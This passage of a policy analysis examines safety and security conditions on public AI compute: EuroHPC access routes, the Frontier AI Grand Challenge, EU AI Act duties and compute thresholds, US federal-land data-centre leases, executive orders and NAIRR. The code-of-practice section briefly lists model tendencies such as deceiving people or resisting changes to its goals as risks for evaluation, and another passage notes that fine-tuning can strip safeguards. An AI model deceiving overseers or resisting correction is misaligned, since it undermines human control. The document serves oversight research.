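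The Governing Board could make up for much of this vagueness. The regulation lets it define "special access conditions" for the AI machines, taking into account the needs of start-ups and researchers. That power seems broad enough for the Board to require developers to test large models before release. The regulation also lists support for testing, evaluation and validation among an AI factory's services, so the factory could help developers meet such a requirement.

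### How EuroHPC selects users

Companies can apply to EuroHPC for AI factory time in three ways, depending on how many GPU hours they need. One GPU hour is an hour's use of one AI chip.

| | Playground | Fast Lane | Large Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Small | Up to 50,000 GPU hours | More than 50,000 GPU hours |
| Duration | 1 to 3 months | 1 to 3 months | 3, 6 or 12 months |
| Decision | 2 working days | 4 working days | 10 working days after a cut-off date |
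| Selection | First come, first served | First come, first served | Expert review |

Under EuroHPC JU's *Playground Access to AI factories* (2025), applicants submit a brief application, which goes through an eligibility check and a technical assessment but no competitive selection. Any ethics review at this stage would have to be part of the eligibility check. In two days, an assessor can spot a plainly unlawful purpose but can hardly examine a company's safety practices.

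That seems proportionate for small experiments, but less obviously so for the upper end of EuroHPC JU's *Fast Lane Access to AI factories*. Under the earlier assumptions for the gigafactories, 50,000 hours on H100 chips provide about 7 × 10^22 operations, less than 1% of the systemic-risk threshold. A company could not train a leading model from scratch with this much computing power, but it could fine-tune a powerful open model, which can remove the model's safeguards.

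Large Scale applications get more scrutiny. A EuroHPC panel of experts evaluates them, according to slides in EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Policy* (2025). A copy of the call in Granted's grant-search listing, *EuroHPC JU Large Scale Access to AI Factories for Industrial AI Innovation*, also mentions a technical review. The experts on the panel are best placed to ask what a proposed model might be able to do and how the applicant will test it.

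Whether reviewers ask about safety probably depends on the criteria. For its separate science track, EuroHPC JU (2025) describes a "focus on ethical Artificial Intelligence" but has reviewers assess proposals on excellence, on innovation and impact, and on quality of implementation. An earlier call for companies and public bodies, which EuroHPC JU (2024) opened before the new regulation, used almost the same criteria. Two independent experts reviewed each proposal, which needed at least 3 out of 5 on every criterion and at least 10 points in total, so scores of 3, 3 and 4 were enough. A reviewer worried about misuse would most naturally have raised it under "potential impacts", where it would have been weighed against the project's expected benefits.

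According to the access-policy slides, companies that won a challenge award from the European Innovation Council's Accelerator, an EU funding scheme for start-ups, get priority and need no further evaluation. The same applies to EU-funded research projects on the science track. The EU's research programme has its own ethics review, so reviewers may already have looked at these projects. But they will have assessed the project described in the grant application, perhaps years before anyone planned the training run.

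Outsiders cannot easily tell whether EuroHPC has ever rejected an applicant under Article 16(2a). In the 2024 call, the review office emailed its decisions to applicants, and the clause on publishing names and reports covered only projects that received computing hours. A refusal on ethical grounds would therefore normally be known only to EuroHPC and the applicant. An annual count of refusals by reason would show whether the criterion has any effect without revealing applicants' business plans.

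### What users agree to

EuroHPC JU's *FAQs* on the AI factories list three general commitments for users: acknowledging EuroHPC's resources in their publications, contributing to dissemination events and submitting a report when the allocation ends. None of these concerns the safety of a model, although the report could easily be adapted to cover it. The FAQs leave further conditions to the documents for each call.

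In the 2024 call, research groups had to submit a final report on their results and their experience with the machine within three months of the end of an allocation. Groups that failed to do so risked disqualification from future calls. EuroHPC could require a section on safety tests under the same penalty, but a developer might release its model before the report is due. The progress report that EuroHPC uses for Large Scale allocations would be a better place for this section, since users still need their remaining hours when they write that report.

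The 2024 call also required applicants to promise not to use their results for military purposes, so EuroHPC has evidently been willing to limit what users do with a model after they finish using the machine. But the promise bound only the applicant. If the applicant published its model's weights, an army could download them without being bound by the promise.

The centres that host the machines also set their own rules, some of which go further. *Discoverer Acceptable Use Policy (AUP)* (Kolev, 2026) sets the terms for Discoverer, a EuroHPC supercomputer in Sofia with a smaller GPU cluster called Discoverer+. Everyone with an account must accept them, including users whose computing hours come from EuroHPC. Users must report suspected security incidents, compromised accounts, malware and policy violations "without undue delay", and may not work on weapons or military systems. Where the AI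 Act applies to their work, they must "implement appropriate risk management and documentation".

This last clause turns a statutory duty into a contractual one, so the consortium that runs Discoverer can apply its own penalties. It can issue a warning, cancel jobs, suspend or revoke access, and count the breach against future applications. But the clause is too general to require any particular test. It doesn't specify what "appropriate" means, and users don't have to show their documentation to anyone. It may also have little effect during training, because most of the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models begin when the provider puts the model on the market.

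The incident clause, like the reporting duties under NIS2, protects the machine and does not clearly cover harm that a finished model causes elsewhere. Once the user no longer has credentials and the retention periods for its data have ended, only the policy's provisions on confidentiality, misuse records and publication acknowledgements still apply. A former user must therefore still credit Discoverer in its papers, but does not have to report what its model does.

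Discoverer's operators monitor network traffic and usage but do not routinely inspect the content of datasets. They can look at stored data if the law, an audit right or a well-founded security concern requires it. A user's work must also match the approved proposal, so the host has reason to intervene if, for instance, a medical imaging project starts training a large language model. That change would be visible in the project's use of the chips.

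### Security in the supercomputer purchases

EuroHPC buys the machines for the AI factories. Article 12a of its regulation requires supplier selection to address supply-chain security. The Governing Board may also restrict which suppliers can take part if it can justify this on security grounds.

In March 2026, for example, EuroHPC JU's *Acquisition, delivery, installation & hardware and software maintenance of "NLAIF" AI-optimised supercomputer* (2026) invited bids for a Dutch machine worth about €64 million. EuroHPC wanted it to improve on existing systems in performance for the total cost, usability, versatility, reliability, energy efficiency and security. Security was described as "including data security and the provision of Secure Processing Environments", which are closed workspaces where approved users can analyse sensitive data but not copy it out. The call page gives no weights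 for the six areas.

Secure processing environments are meant for sensitive data, such as health records, but they could also make outside testing of models easier. A developer reluctant to send unreleased weights to an evaluator might agree to a test inside such an environment on the machine where it trained the model. The hardware contract can provide for the environment, but the access terms would have to require developers to use it for testing.

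### The Frontier AI Grand Challenge

On 13 February 2026 the European Commission and EuroHPC opened the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, a contest for a much larger allocation. The single winner would receive up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's computing capacity for a year, according to the Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026). The Commission wanted an open, general-purpose model that would outperform the state of the art on a range of tasks.

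Cineca's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge”* (2026) lists the main conditions. Cineca is the Italian centre that hosts the Leonardo supercomputer, and AI-BOOST is the EU-funded project that ran the contest. The model had to have a modular architecture and at least 400 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. An EU-based, EU-controlled company had to lead the bid. Applicants needed expertise in all official EU languages and experience developing models with more than 100 billion parameters. They also had to accept "full alignment with the EU AI Act" and open science principles, including open weights. European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Call for SMEs to Join the Frontier AI Grand Challenge* adds a commitment to European values.

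The experience requirement must have excluded most European developers, but the Italian company Domyn could meet it. According to heise online's *400 Billion Parameter Model*, Domyn had already built models with 263 billion and 355 billion parameters, designed for regulated industries such as finance and defence. On 19 June, the European Commission announced in *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026) that the EUROPA consortium, led by Domyn, had won. EUROPA will develop an open-source model that covers all 24 official EU languages.

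The organisers referred applicants to a Guide for Applicants for the detailed rules. The announcements do not give the weights of the selection criteria, milestones for releasing the computing hours, or tests that the model must pass before publication. If EUROPA has to submit its model for testing, that duty comes from the guide or from its agreement with the organisers. The safety-related conditions in the announcements concern the AI Act and European values, a term as vague here as in Article 16(2a).

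Testing before release matters more for this model than for most because EUROPA will not be able to recall copies of the weights that people have downloaded. A company that runs a closed model can block a user, add a filter or withdraw the model when it discovers a problem. Publishing the weights does let any researcher examine the model in depth, including for signs of misalignment, without Domyn's permission. The findings could help with the next model and warn users of this one, but they would come too late to stop the release.

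### What AI Act compliance requires

As in the gigafactory tender, the AI Act applies whether or not the contest requires compliance, so the condition mainly gives the organisers a remedy of their own. They could presumably withhold computing hours from a consortium that was not preparing to comply. Under the Act, the Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The provider is whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. In EUROPA's case this is probably Domyn, because the Commission's guidelines of July 2025 usually treat a consortium's coordinator as the provider. Providers' duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to fine since August 2026.

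Article 53 sets out the basic duties. A provider must keep technical documentation for the authorities, including the results of any evaluations, and give companies that build on the model the information they need. It must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content used for training. If the provider releases the model under a free and open-source licence and makes its weights, architecture and usage information public, the first two duties do not apply. This exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, whose providers also have the duties in Article 55.

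| Duty | Open-source model without systemic risk | Other model without systemic risk | Model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Technical documentation for the authorities | No | Yes | Yes |
| Information for companies building on the model | No | Yes | Yes |
| Model evaluation, including adversarial testing | No | No | Yes |
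| Assessment and reduction of systemic risks | No | No | Yes |
| Reports of serious incidents | No | No | Yes |
| Cybersecurity for the model and its infrastructure | No | No | Yes |

The contest's open-weights requirement therefore partly weakens its other main condition, "full alignment with the EU AI Act", because it makes the winner likely to qualify for the exemption. Unless EUROPA's model counts as posing systemic risk, these articles will require Domyn to write a copyright policy and a summary of its training data, but not to test the model for dangerous capabilities.

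If the model does count, its provider must test it adversarially, which means deliberately trying to make it behave harmfully, and must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The provider's cybersecurity duty also covers the model's physical infrastructure, but a provider using EuroHPC doesn't control the building or the network. Domyn would therefore need assurances from the public centre that hosts its training run, so the developer would be asking the state for security conditions rather than the reverse.

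A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 gives the details, with chapters on transparency and copyright for all general-purpose models and a chapter on safety and security for those with systemic risk. Providers that sign the code can use it to demonstrate compliance, while others have to show the Commission in some other way that they comply. Domyn was on the Commission's list of signatories in August 2025.

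The safety and security chapter asks signatories to assess four risks in particular: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control over the model. Assessing loss of control comes close to alignment testing, because signatories must consider model tendencies such as deceiving people or resisting changes to its goals. They send the AI Office a report on the model's risks around the time of release. They must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified. Their first report on a serious incident is due within 2 to 15 days, depending on the kind of harm. The code's security measures apply until the developer publishes the weights, so for EUROPA they would protect the model mainly during training.

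### Which side of the threshold the model falls on

Whether EUROPA's model crosses the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 operations depends mainly on its design and the amount of training data. A common estimate for language models is:

Computation = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the words and word fragments in the training data. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token. About two of these, a multiplication and an addition, go into making the prediction, and about four go into working out how to adjust the parameter. In a dense model, every parameter is active for every token. A mixture-of-experts model consists partly of many smaller networks, the "experts", and sends each token through only a few of them. It can therefore have very many parameters but use only a small fraction of them at a time. The contest announcements give mixture-of-experts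 as their example of a modular architecture.

The following table uses assumed inputs, and EUROPA may choose quite different ones. The last column assumes H100 chips running at 40% of their peak speed.

| Assumed design | Active parameters | Training tokens | Operations | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts, 400 billion parameters in total | 40 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^24 | 2.5 million |
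| Same model, more data | 40 billion | 42 trillion | 10^25 | 7 million |
| Mixture of experts with larger active part | 111 billion | 15 trillion | 10^25 | 7 million |
| Dense model | 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | 25 million |

The first and last designs both meet the contest's minimum of 400 billion parameters, but the dense model needs ten times as much computation as the mixture of experts. This puts the dense model well above the threshold, while the mixture of experts is at about a third of it. Both designs resemble real models from 2024. DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens for DeepSeek-V3, which gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Meta reported 3.8 × 10^25 operations for its dense Llama 3.1 model with 405 billion parameters.

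The size of the prize also points towards the lower end. Interface's *The European Union's AI Factories*, a policy brief from October 2025, lists 24,000 advanced Nvidia chips in JUPITER and 4,480 in MareNostrum 5 in Barcelona. If each counts as one H100, 2.5% of the two machines for a year is about 6.2 million GPU hours, or 9 × 10^24 operations. EuroHPC's older machines and the new ones it is installing would add to this. If the 2.5% refers only to the EU's share of the hours, the figure would be half as large or less. So the prize would be more than enough to train the mixture of experts in the first row. It would not be enough to train the dense model unless EuroHPC's capacity were about four times that of these two machines.

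Interface concluded that the AI factories were suited to medium-sized models and could not match the private machines used for models with hundreds of billions of parameters. The calculation supports this conclusion for dense models, but the conclusion is too pessimistic for mixture-of-experts models, at least in terms of raw computing power, because their total number of parameters is a poor guide to how much computation training requires.

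The estimate of 3.6 × 10^24 covers only the main training run, while the AI Act counts all computation that improves the model before release, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. To reach the threshold, the consortium would have to use almost twice as much computation on this other work as on the main run. That is possible, since developers now use a lot of computation after the main run to train models to reason, and Domyn could add hours from other machines. But a consortium that wanted to avoid the extra duties could plan its training to stay below the threshold.

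A model below the 10^25 threshold can also pose systemic risk. Under Article 51, the classification depends on whether the model has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Exceeding the threshold only creates a presumption that a model has them. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, considering factors such as the number of business users.

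The organisers asked for a model that beats the state of the art. A model that did so across the board would have high-impact capabilities, however little computation its training took, and Domyn would then have to notify the Commission within two weeks and take on the full set of duties. But a model with the training budget of DeepSeek-V3 is unlikely to match the leading models of late 2026, which are far ahead of DeepSeek-V3's generation. Domyn is more likely to produce a capable open model that stays outside the systemic-risk rules.

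For such a model, the contest's reference to the AI Act would not secure capability tests or incident reports. The organisers could have required the winner to follow the code's safety and security chapter regardless of how much computation it used, so that the obligation did not depend on the model's architecture. Domyn had already signed the code, so this would have been a fairly modest request, though the consortium would have had to spend time and money that a small developer can't easily spare. The requirement would also have given the organisers a reason to hold back some of the computing hours until they had seen the test results.

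The same gap exists in ordinary access to the AI factories. The Large Scale listing gives a monthly limit of 339,000 GPU hours on MareNostrum 5, or about 4.1 million a year. That is more than the 2.5 million in the table's first row, so a company could in principle train a 400-billion-parameter mixture of experts without winning any contest. Heavy demand makes an allocation of that size unlikely, and the listing shows MareNostrum 5 as closed to new allocations. If EuroHPC did grant one, the developer would not have made even the contest's commitment to open weights.

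## Federal land for AI data centres in the United States

EuroHPC pays for machines or for hours on them, while the US Departments of Energy and Defense can offer AI companies land, including large sites left over from the nuclear weapons programme. On 14 January 2025, six days before he left office, President Joe Biden ordered the two departments to lease some of their land for AI. His Executive Order 14141, published in the Federal Register as *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), went further than EuroHPC on model testing because it would have required data-centre operators to cooperate with a government testing body. President Donald Trump revoked the order six months later, and the Energy Department has since sought tenants without it.

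### Lease terms under Executive Order 14141

Biden told each department to look for at least three sites that could hold a "frontier AI data center", meaning one able to develop a model that roughly matches or beats the state of the art. The departments had to invite proposals by the end of March 2025 and announce the winners by the end of June. The winners would own the data centres, pay fair market value for the land and cover the government's costs. The target for full operation was the end of 2027.

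The order bound only the departments, and a company would have taken on duties by signing a lease. The secretaries of defense and energy had to include the first five conditions in this table in leases, but could leave out any that went beyond their legal powers or did not serve national security or the public interest. The sixth condition was to come later, in regulations.

| Condition | Who would have had to comply | What the departments or others still had to settle |
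|---|---|---|
| Cyber, supply-chain and physical security standards, covering model weights | Parties to the lease | Which standards to apply |
| Memorandum with the AI Safety Institute on evaluating models | Owners or operators of frontier data centres | Depth and timing of the tests |
| Recurring assessments of what models mean for national security | Owners or operators of AI data centres | Frequency and method |
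| Reports on investors, and limits on risky ones | Companies contracting with the departments | Whom to exclude |
| Advanced chips made in the US, or a plan to qualify them for use | AI developers that own and operate a frontier data centre | The share of such chips |
| Extra safeguards for computing hardware | Frontier sites on the departments' land | The rules and the penalties |

The security standards had the widest reach. They covered facilities, equipment, data and model weights that anyone developed, used or stored at the site, so they would have protected customers' weights as well as the tenant's. Like EuroHPC in its gigafactory tender, Biden did not set a protection level for weights. But he told the Commerce Department to choose the standards through its National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and NIST's AI Safety Institute. The AI Safety Institute also had to write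 security guidelines for training frontier models.

Operators had to sign a memorandum of understanding with the AI Safety Institute to "facilitate collaborative research and evaluations" on models at the site, to assess national-security or other significant risks. That wording could cover alignment testing, which the order didn't mention. A memorandum of understanding usually records what two parties intend to do and is hard to enforce in court, so the evaluation duty was weaker than it looks. An operator that refused to sign would have breached its lease, but one that signed and then withheld a model might not have, unless the lease also required access.

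A tenant might also have had no model of its own to hand over, because the departments were not supposed to require a data centre's owner to operate it or do the work there. If a property company had signed the lease and the memorandum, the memorandum would have covered the models its customers ran at the site, but the company would have needed a flow-down clause to get access to them.

The lease terms required tenants to disclose who was investing in the data centre and in the models running there, and to keep out anyone the secretaries objected to on national-security grounds. They did not expressly require tenants to report break-ins or harm caused by a model, although the security standards or the later hardware regulations might have done so.

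Before signing any agreement, the departments would have had to ask bidders for a plan of security measures, including who could enter the site, and a description of the training work planned there. Safety and security measures were one of 16 selection criteria, none of which had a fixed weight.

The Defense and Energy Departments, as landlords, would have been responsible for most of the enforcement. The AI Safety Institute could choose standards and run tests, but the order gave it no power to penalize a tenant that didn't cooperate. Only the hardware regulations, due by January 2026, had to include penalties. The Defense Department was to write these regulations for its own sites, and the Energy Department was to impose much the same rules as far as the law allowed.

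### Revocation before any lease

Trump revoked Biden's order on 23 July 2025 in Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025). The White House said in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), that he did so because the order would have burdened data centres on federal land with "pages of DEI [diversity, equity and inclusion] and climate requirements".

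The White House's stated reason for revoking the order was accurate about climate, since tenants would have had to match their electricity use hour by hour with new clean power. The lease terms did not mention diversity, though the selection criteria included labour standards and benefits for local communities. The revocation also ended the security and evaluation terms, although the stated reason did not concern them.

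The Energy Department had not signed a lease by then. In April 2025 it named 16 possible sites and asked industry for information, but did not invite proposals until September. The Defense Department appears not to have signed a lease under Biden's order either.

Revoking the order removed the instruction to include these terms in leases, but the departments could still negotiate similar ones. Trump's order also directed the Commerce Department to launch financial support, such as loans, grants and tax incentives, for qualifying projects, including data centres that add more than 100 megawatts of electricity demand. Conditions could also be attached to this support.

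### Four sites, four solicitations

On 24 July, the day after the revocation, the Energy Department chose four of the 16 sites. The acreage and deadlines below come from *Department Of Energy Solicits Proposals For AI Data Centers And Co-located Power* (2025), a comparison of the four solicitations by the law firm Perkins Coie.

| Site | Land | Proposals due | Last reported position |
|---|---|---|---|
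| Idaho National Laboratory | 44,000 acres prioritised | 7 November 2025 | Selection due in December 2025, outcome unclear |
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | About 245 acres | 1 December 2025 | Proposals turned down for now |
| Savannah River, South Carolina | 250 to 450 acres, from tracts of over 3,100 | Early December 2025 | Amentum chosen to negotiate a lease |
| Paducah, Kentucky | About 785 acres | 30 January 2026 | Brookfield chosen to develop and operate the campus |

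Each solicitation allowed a data centre with its own power supply, a data centre first and power later, or a power project alone. Each also used the same words to describe the purpose of the lease, which covered everything from designing and financing the facilities to decommissioning them. The description covers computing equipment, cooling and energy supply in detail but does not mention the models that tenants or their customers would train.

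According to Perkins Coie, the Department of Energy would evaluate proposals on technological readiness, financial viability and plans for obtaining permits. *DOE Opportunity to Lease INL Land for AI Data Centers* (McDonald, Greenberg and colleagues, 2025) lists "secure, scalable" and efficient infrastructure among the aims for Idaho, along with support for the department's missions in science, energy or national security. The security aim could influence the choice of tenant, but it doesn't oblige the tenant to meet any particular standard.

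Hogan Lovells' *DOE opens the door to AI data centers and energy projects*, a summary of the department's briefing for Idaho bidders, reports that the negotiated leases would set out each side's rights and responsibilities. Neither it nor the other two law firms' summaries mention model evaluation. But all three firms were writing for developers and energy companies, who care most about land, power and permits, so they could easily have left out a security annex. The solicitations also set out lease terms of their own, so the summaries alone do not show that evaluation or detailed security duties are absent.

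The sites' nuclear history provides some protection. Savannah River produced about 36 tonnes of plutonium for weapons and still houses a national laboratory and nuclear waste. Perkins Coie expects that tenants there will have to coordinate closely with federal operations, and warns of potentially burdensome safety protocols at Oak Ridge. Such rules may make it harder for an intruder to reach the building, but they were written for nuclear sites and would do little against a hacker who copies model weights over the network or an employee of the AI company who steals them.

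Under the Idaho terms, tenants would pay rent mainly in cash, but they could also propose contributions in kind and discuss supplying computing resources to the department. If the department accepted computing time as part of the rent, it could allocate that time on its own access terms, much as EuroHPC does, and require users to test their models. Those conditions would not apply to the rest of the data centre.

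### The chosen tenants

The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026), a press release from 29 July, describes the Paducah project. Brookfield, a Canadian investment group, will develop and operate a 1.8-gigawatt data-centre campus, and the power company NextEra will build and own the energy supply. The companies plan to invest more than $100 billion of private money and to finish construction in 2031. The press release covers jobs, electricity prices and power plants in some detail. It does not mention the security of the data centre or the testing of models.

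A campus of this size could train very large models. An H100 chip needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its server and cooling, so 1.8 gigawatts could run about 1.3 million of them. That is 13 times the Phase 2 minimum for a large European gigafactory. On the assumptions used earlier for the gigafactories, these chips could do enough computation to reach the EU's systemic-risk threshold in less than six hours.

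The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, chose the engineering contractor Amentum for an AI data centre project at Savannah River. According to World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026), Amentum will negotiate a phased lease for the 1-gigawatt data centre. Its partner for digital infrastructure is DC BLOX, a data-centre company.

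Neither Brookfield nor Amentum is known for developing frontier models. The companies that train models at these sites will probably rent from them directly or through a cloud company. An evaluation duty in the lease would therefore need to be passed down to those companies, as it would have needed to be under Biden's order.

The department turned down the Oak Ridge proposals. Pounds reported in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* in August 2026 that the department was concentrating on completing and signing leases for Paducah and for Portsmouth in Ohio, which was not one of the original four sites. No text of either lease appears to be public, so it is unclear which security conditions remain in the final terms, or whether Brookfield has to give anyone evaluation access.

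The department seems to have the legal authority to include such conditions, at least at Paducah. Perkins Coie notes that leasing there falls under the Atomic Energy Act and the Hall Amendment, a 1993 law on unneeded property at Energy Department sites. The amendment lets the secretary set terms that promote national security or the public interest. A duty to protect model weights easily fits that language. A duty to test models for national-security risks probably does too, though a tenant could object that testing concerns its customers' business more than the use of the land.

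The government's bargaining power is harder to judge. In Idaho, the department offered no electricity from its own network, no water rights and no fibre connection, and tenants at every site have to pay for construction. But the government can shorten environmental reviews, and federal land is becoming more attractive as communities resist data centres elsewhere. SEJ's *Trump Admin Is Repurposing Federal Land for A.I. Data Centers* (2026), a news summary, describes overcoming local opposition as one of the programme's purposes. Two counties around Oak Ridge have introduced two-year moratoriums, though these do not apply in the city. A developer with few other sites would probably accept a security clause, but might reject one that discouraged its largest customers.

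### Voluntary testing and the June 2026 order

The US government can already test some frontier models without leasing land to their developers. In August 2024, the AI Safety Institute announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. That November, the institute and its British counterpart published tests of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, covering biology, cyberattacks, software development and the model's safeguards. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and kept the voluntary approach. These agreements are made directly with developers, which avoids the flow-down problem. As far as is publicly known, a developer can leave such an agreement without penalty.

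Trump added a second route on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409. Reddy explains in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that national security agencies must build a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities and design a framework around it. A developer can ask whether its unreleased model qualifies as a "covered frontier model" and give the government early access. According to the blog post *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, that access can last up to 30 days before the developer releases the model to other trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days.

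Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that gave the government three days would apparently still comply with the order. A month is enough for a prepared team to run many cyber tests, but it leaves little time to fix a serious problem and test the model again. The framework may specify how deep the access goes, but it is not public. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* says the administration reportedly completed the framework in early August and declined to publish it. In mid-October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was still asking which models the framework covers and who has access to it.

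The order states that it does not create mandatory licensing. Critics of the order, writing in the law and policy journal Just Security, argue that Trump could not lawfully have imposed a licensing requirement anyway, because the order invokes no statute that would authorise one. They expect the courts to stop any attempt to require permits without such a statute.

### Export controls as leverage

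On 12 June, ten days after the order, the administration took models off the market by other means. The Commerce Department used its power over exports to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most powerful models, as Lee (2026) recounts in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Claude Mythos 5. Such a ban can take a model away from Americans too, because an online service cannot easily check every user's nationality. Anthropic was able to restore both models on 1 July, according to Conner.

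OpenAI soon faced similar pressure. On 26 June, it confirmed that it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited group that the federal government had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI accepted this as the best route to wider access but said such a process should not become the long-term default.

A developer deciding whether to join the voluntary framework must now consider what happened to Anthropic. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the result a de facto system of involuntary pre-approval. That seems a fair description for the largest US developers, although their legal duties have not changed. Export controls rest on a statute, but it concerns exports and access by foreigners. It would be a weak basis for blocking a model offered only to Americans, and it does not oblige a company to hand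 over a model for testing.

### Whether leases would still add anything

These powers are a fairly good argument against putting evaluation clauses in leases. The government can approach a developer directly, wherever it trains its models, while a lease covers only what happens at one site. Anthropic and OpenAI had to negotiate over models they had already trained, although they had not rented a federal site to train them. Paducah will not be complete until 2031, so a clause there would not cover most of the frontier models released before then. Withdrawing a model from sale is also a quicker and more credible threat than eviction. If evaluation clauses also deterred tenants, the department could lose a chance to secure the sites and gain little testing in return.

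The current arrangement depends heavily on the people running it. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the action against Anthropic "arbitrary" and suspects that the administration was partly punishing the company for a dispute over military uses of Claude. That motive is unproven, but without published rules, it is hard for anyone, including Anthropic, to check whether the government treated the company as it would treat a competitor. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), citing Politico, reports that some in the industry would now prefer a return to Biden-style regulation.

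A lease could specify in advance which models the government may test, how deeply and when. Projects under the Idaho solicitation were expected to operate for at least ten years, longer than two presidential terms. Executive Order 14141 lasted 190 days before Trump revoked it. If the Energy Department had signed a lease containing the order's evaluation terms during that time, the revocation alone would not have changed the lease. A later administration could still decline to enforce a lease, but it could not add new duties without the tenant's agreement.

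The June order's benchmark measures cyber capabilities. Biden's memorandum would also have covered "other significant risks", which could include biological weapons and models that resist human control. CAISI can test for these risks under its voluntary agreements, but only as long as developers cooperate.

Congress could provide more certainty than either approach by making testing a legal duty. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) argues that the June order already contains the basic structure of a workable system and that its main failing is that participation is voluntary. A statute would also cover developers on private land, which would remove most of the reason for putting evaluation clauses in leases.

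The case for security clauses is much stronger, because neither the voluntary agreements nor the public terms of the June order require a data-centre operator to protect the weights of its customers' models. Testing a model before release does not help if someone steals it during training. The operator can provide most of the protection, and on federal land it is likely to be the company that signs the lease. The Energy Department could therefore get most of the benefit of a security clause without binding the developer. The department has the best chance of obtaining a clause before it signs a lease, while companies such as Amentum are still negotiating for the land.

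## The US National AI Research Resource and the Genesis Mission

The US government also gives computing time directly to researchers, mainly through the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR). Applicants will train the models themselves, so access terms can bind them directly. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's university research, leads the programme. The NSF has run a pilot since January 2024 and named a long-term operator in September 2026. The Energy Department's Genesis Mission, which began in November 2025, uses far larger machines and has stricter security rules.

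### The task force's design

Congress called for a plan for the NAIRR in 2020. The NAIRR Task Force's resulting report, *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023), proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years on computing power, data and training. The users would be researchers and students at universities, non-profits and public bodies, plus small companies with federal research grants. One of the NAIRR's four goals was to advance trustworthy AI, and the Task Force hoped wider access would help research on auditing, testing and AI safety.

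The plan divided the system into two security zones. NAIRR-Open would work like existing academic supercomputers, with a single login and fairly light controls. NAIRR-Secure would consist of closed environments for legally protected data, such as health records. The plan also adopted the Five Safes, a framework for handling sensitive data that covers projects, people, settings, data and outputs. Under the framework, each project and its members undergo review, users sign security agreements, and the operator controls what users export.

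The report used "must" for some duties and "should" for others:

| Recommendation | Who would act | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly training on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties | All users | Required before access |
| Allocation reviews based on scientific integrity and ethics | Operator | Must |
| Compliance with federal rules on protected data | Operator | Must |
| Specific ethics criteria for judging proposals | Operator, with an ethics board | Should |
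| Open and secure zones | Operator | Should |
| Federal security guidelines and the Five Safes | Operator | Should |
| Use of the government's voluntary AI risk framework | Operator | Should consider |

The wording isn't entirely consistent. For example, users "must" sign security agreements under the Five Safes, but the operator only "should" adopt them. The task force could only advise, so even its mandatory items would take effect only if NSF or Congress acted.

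The ethics criteria would have covered privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. A reviewer could have used them to object to a face-recognition system trained on scraped photographs, but they were much less suited to assessing a model that might help someone design a pathogen. The check on outputs comes closer to a model test, because the operator would examine what leaves the secure zone, but its purpose is to prevent leaks of confidential data. A model that had memorised no patient records could pass regardless of its other capabilities.

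Two other recommendations would have been useful for safety conditions. The first was to review larger requests more strictly, which would have given the operator an obvious point at which to ask for a testing plan. The second was that the NAIRR should have at least one machine able to train models with a trillion parameters. By the formula used earlier for EUROPA, training a dense model of that size on 15 trillion tokens would take 9 × 10^25 operations, nine times the EU's systemic-risk threshold. The NAIRR Task Force also wanted products developed with federal funds to be open source by default, so the model's weights might well have been made public.

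### What the pilot asks of its users

The pilot combined time on federally funded supercomputers with contributions from companies, including cloud credits and access to models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Researchers apply for a full allocation with a proposal of up to three pages.

The NAIRR Pilot gave priority to "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI" in its first call, in 2024. The suggested topics included testing AI systems, defending models against attack, and making sure that a model's behaviour "aligns with societal values and obeys safety guarantees". According to FedScoop's *NSF, Energy announce first 35 projects to access National AI Research Resource*, NSF's director said that reviewers had rated 50 projects positively but that there weren't yet resources for all of them.

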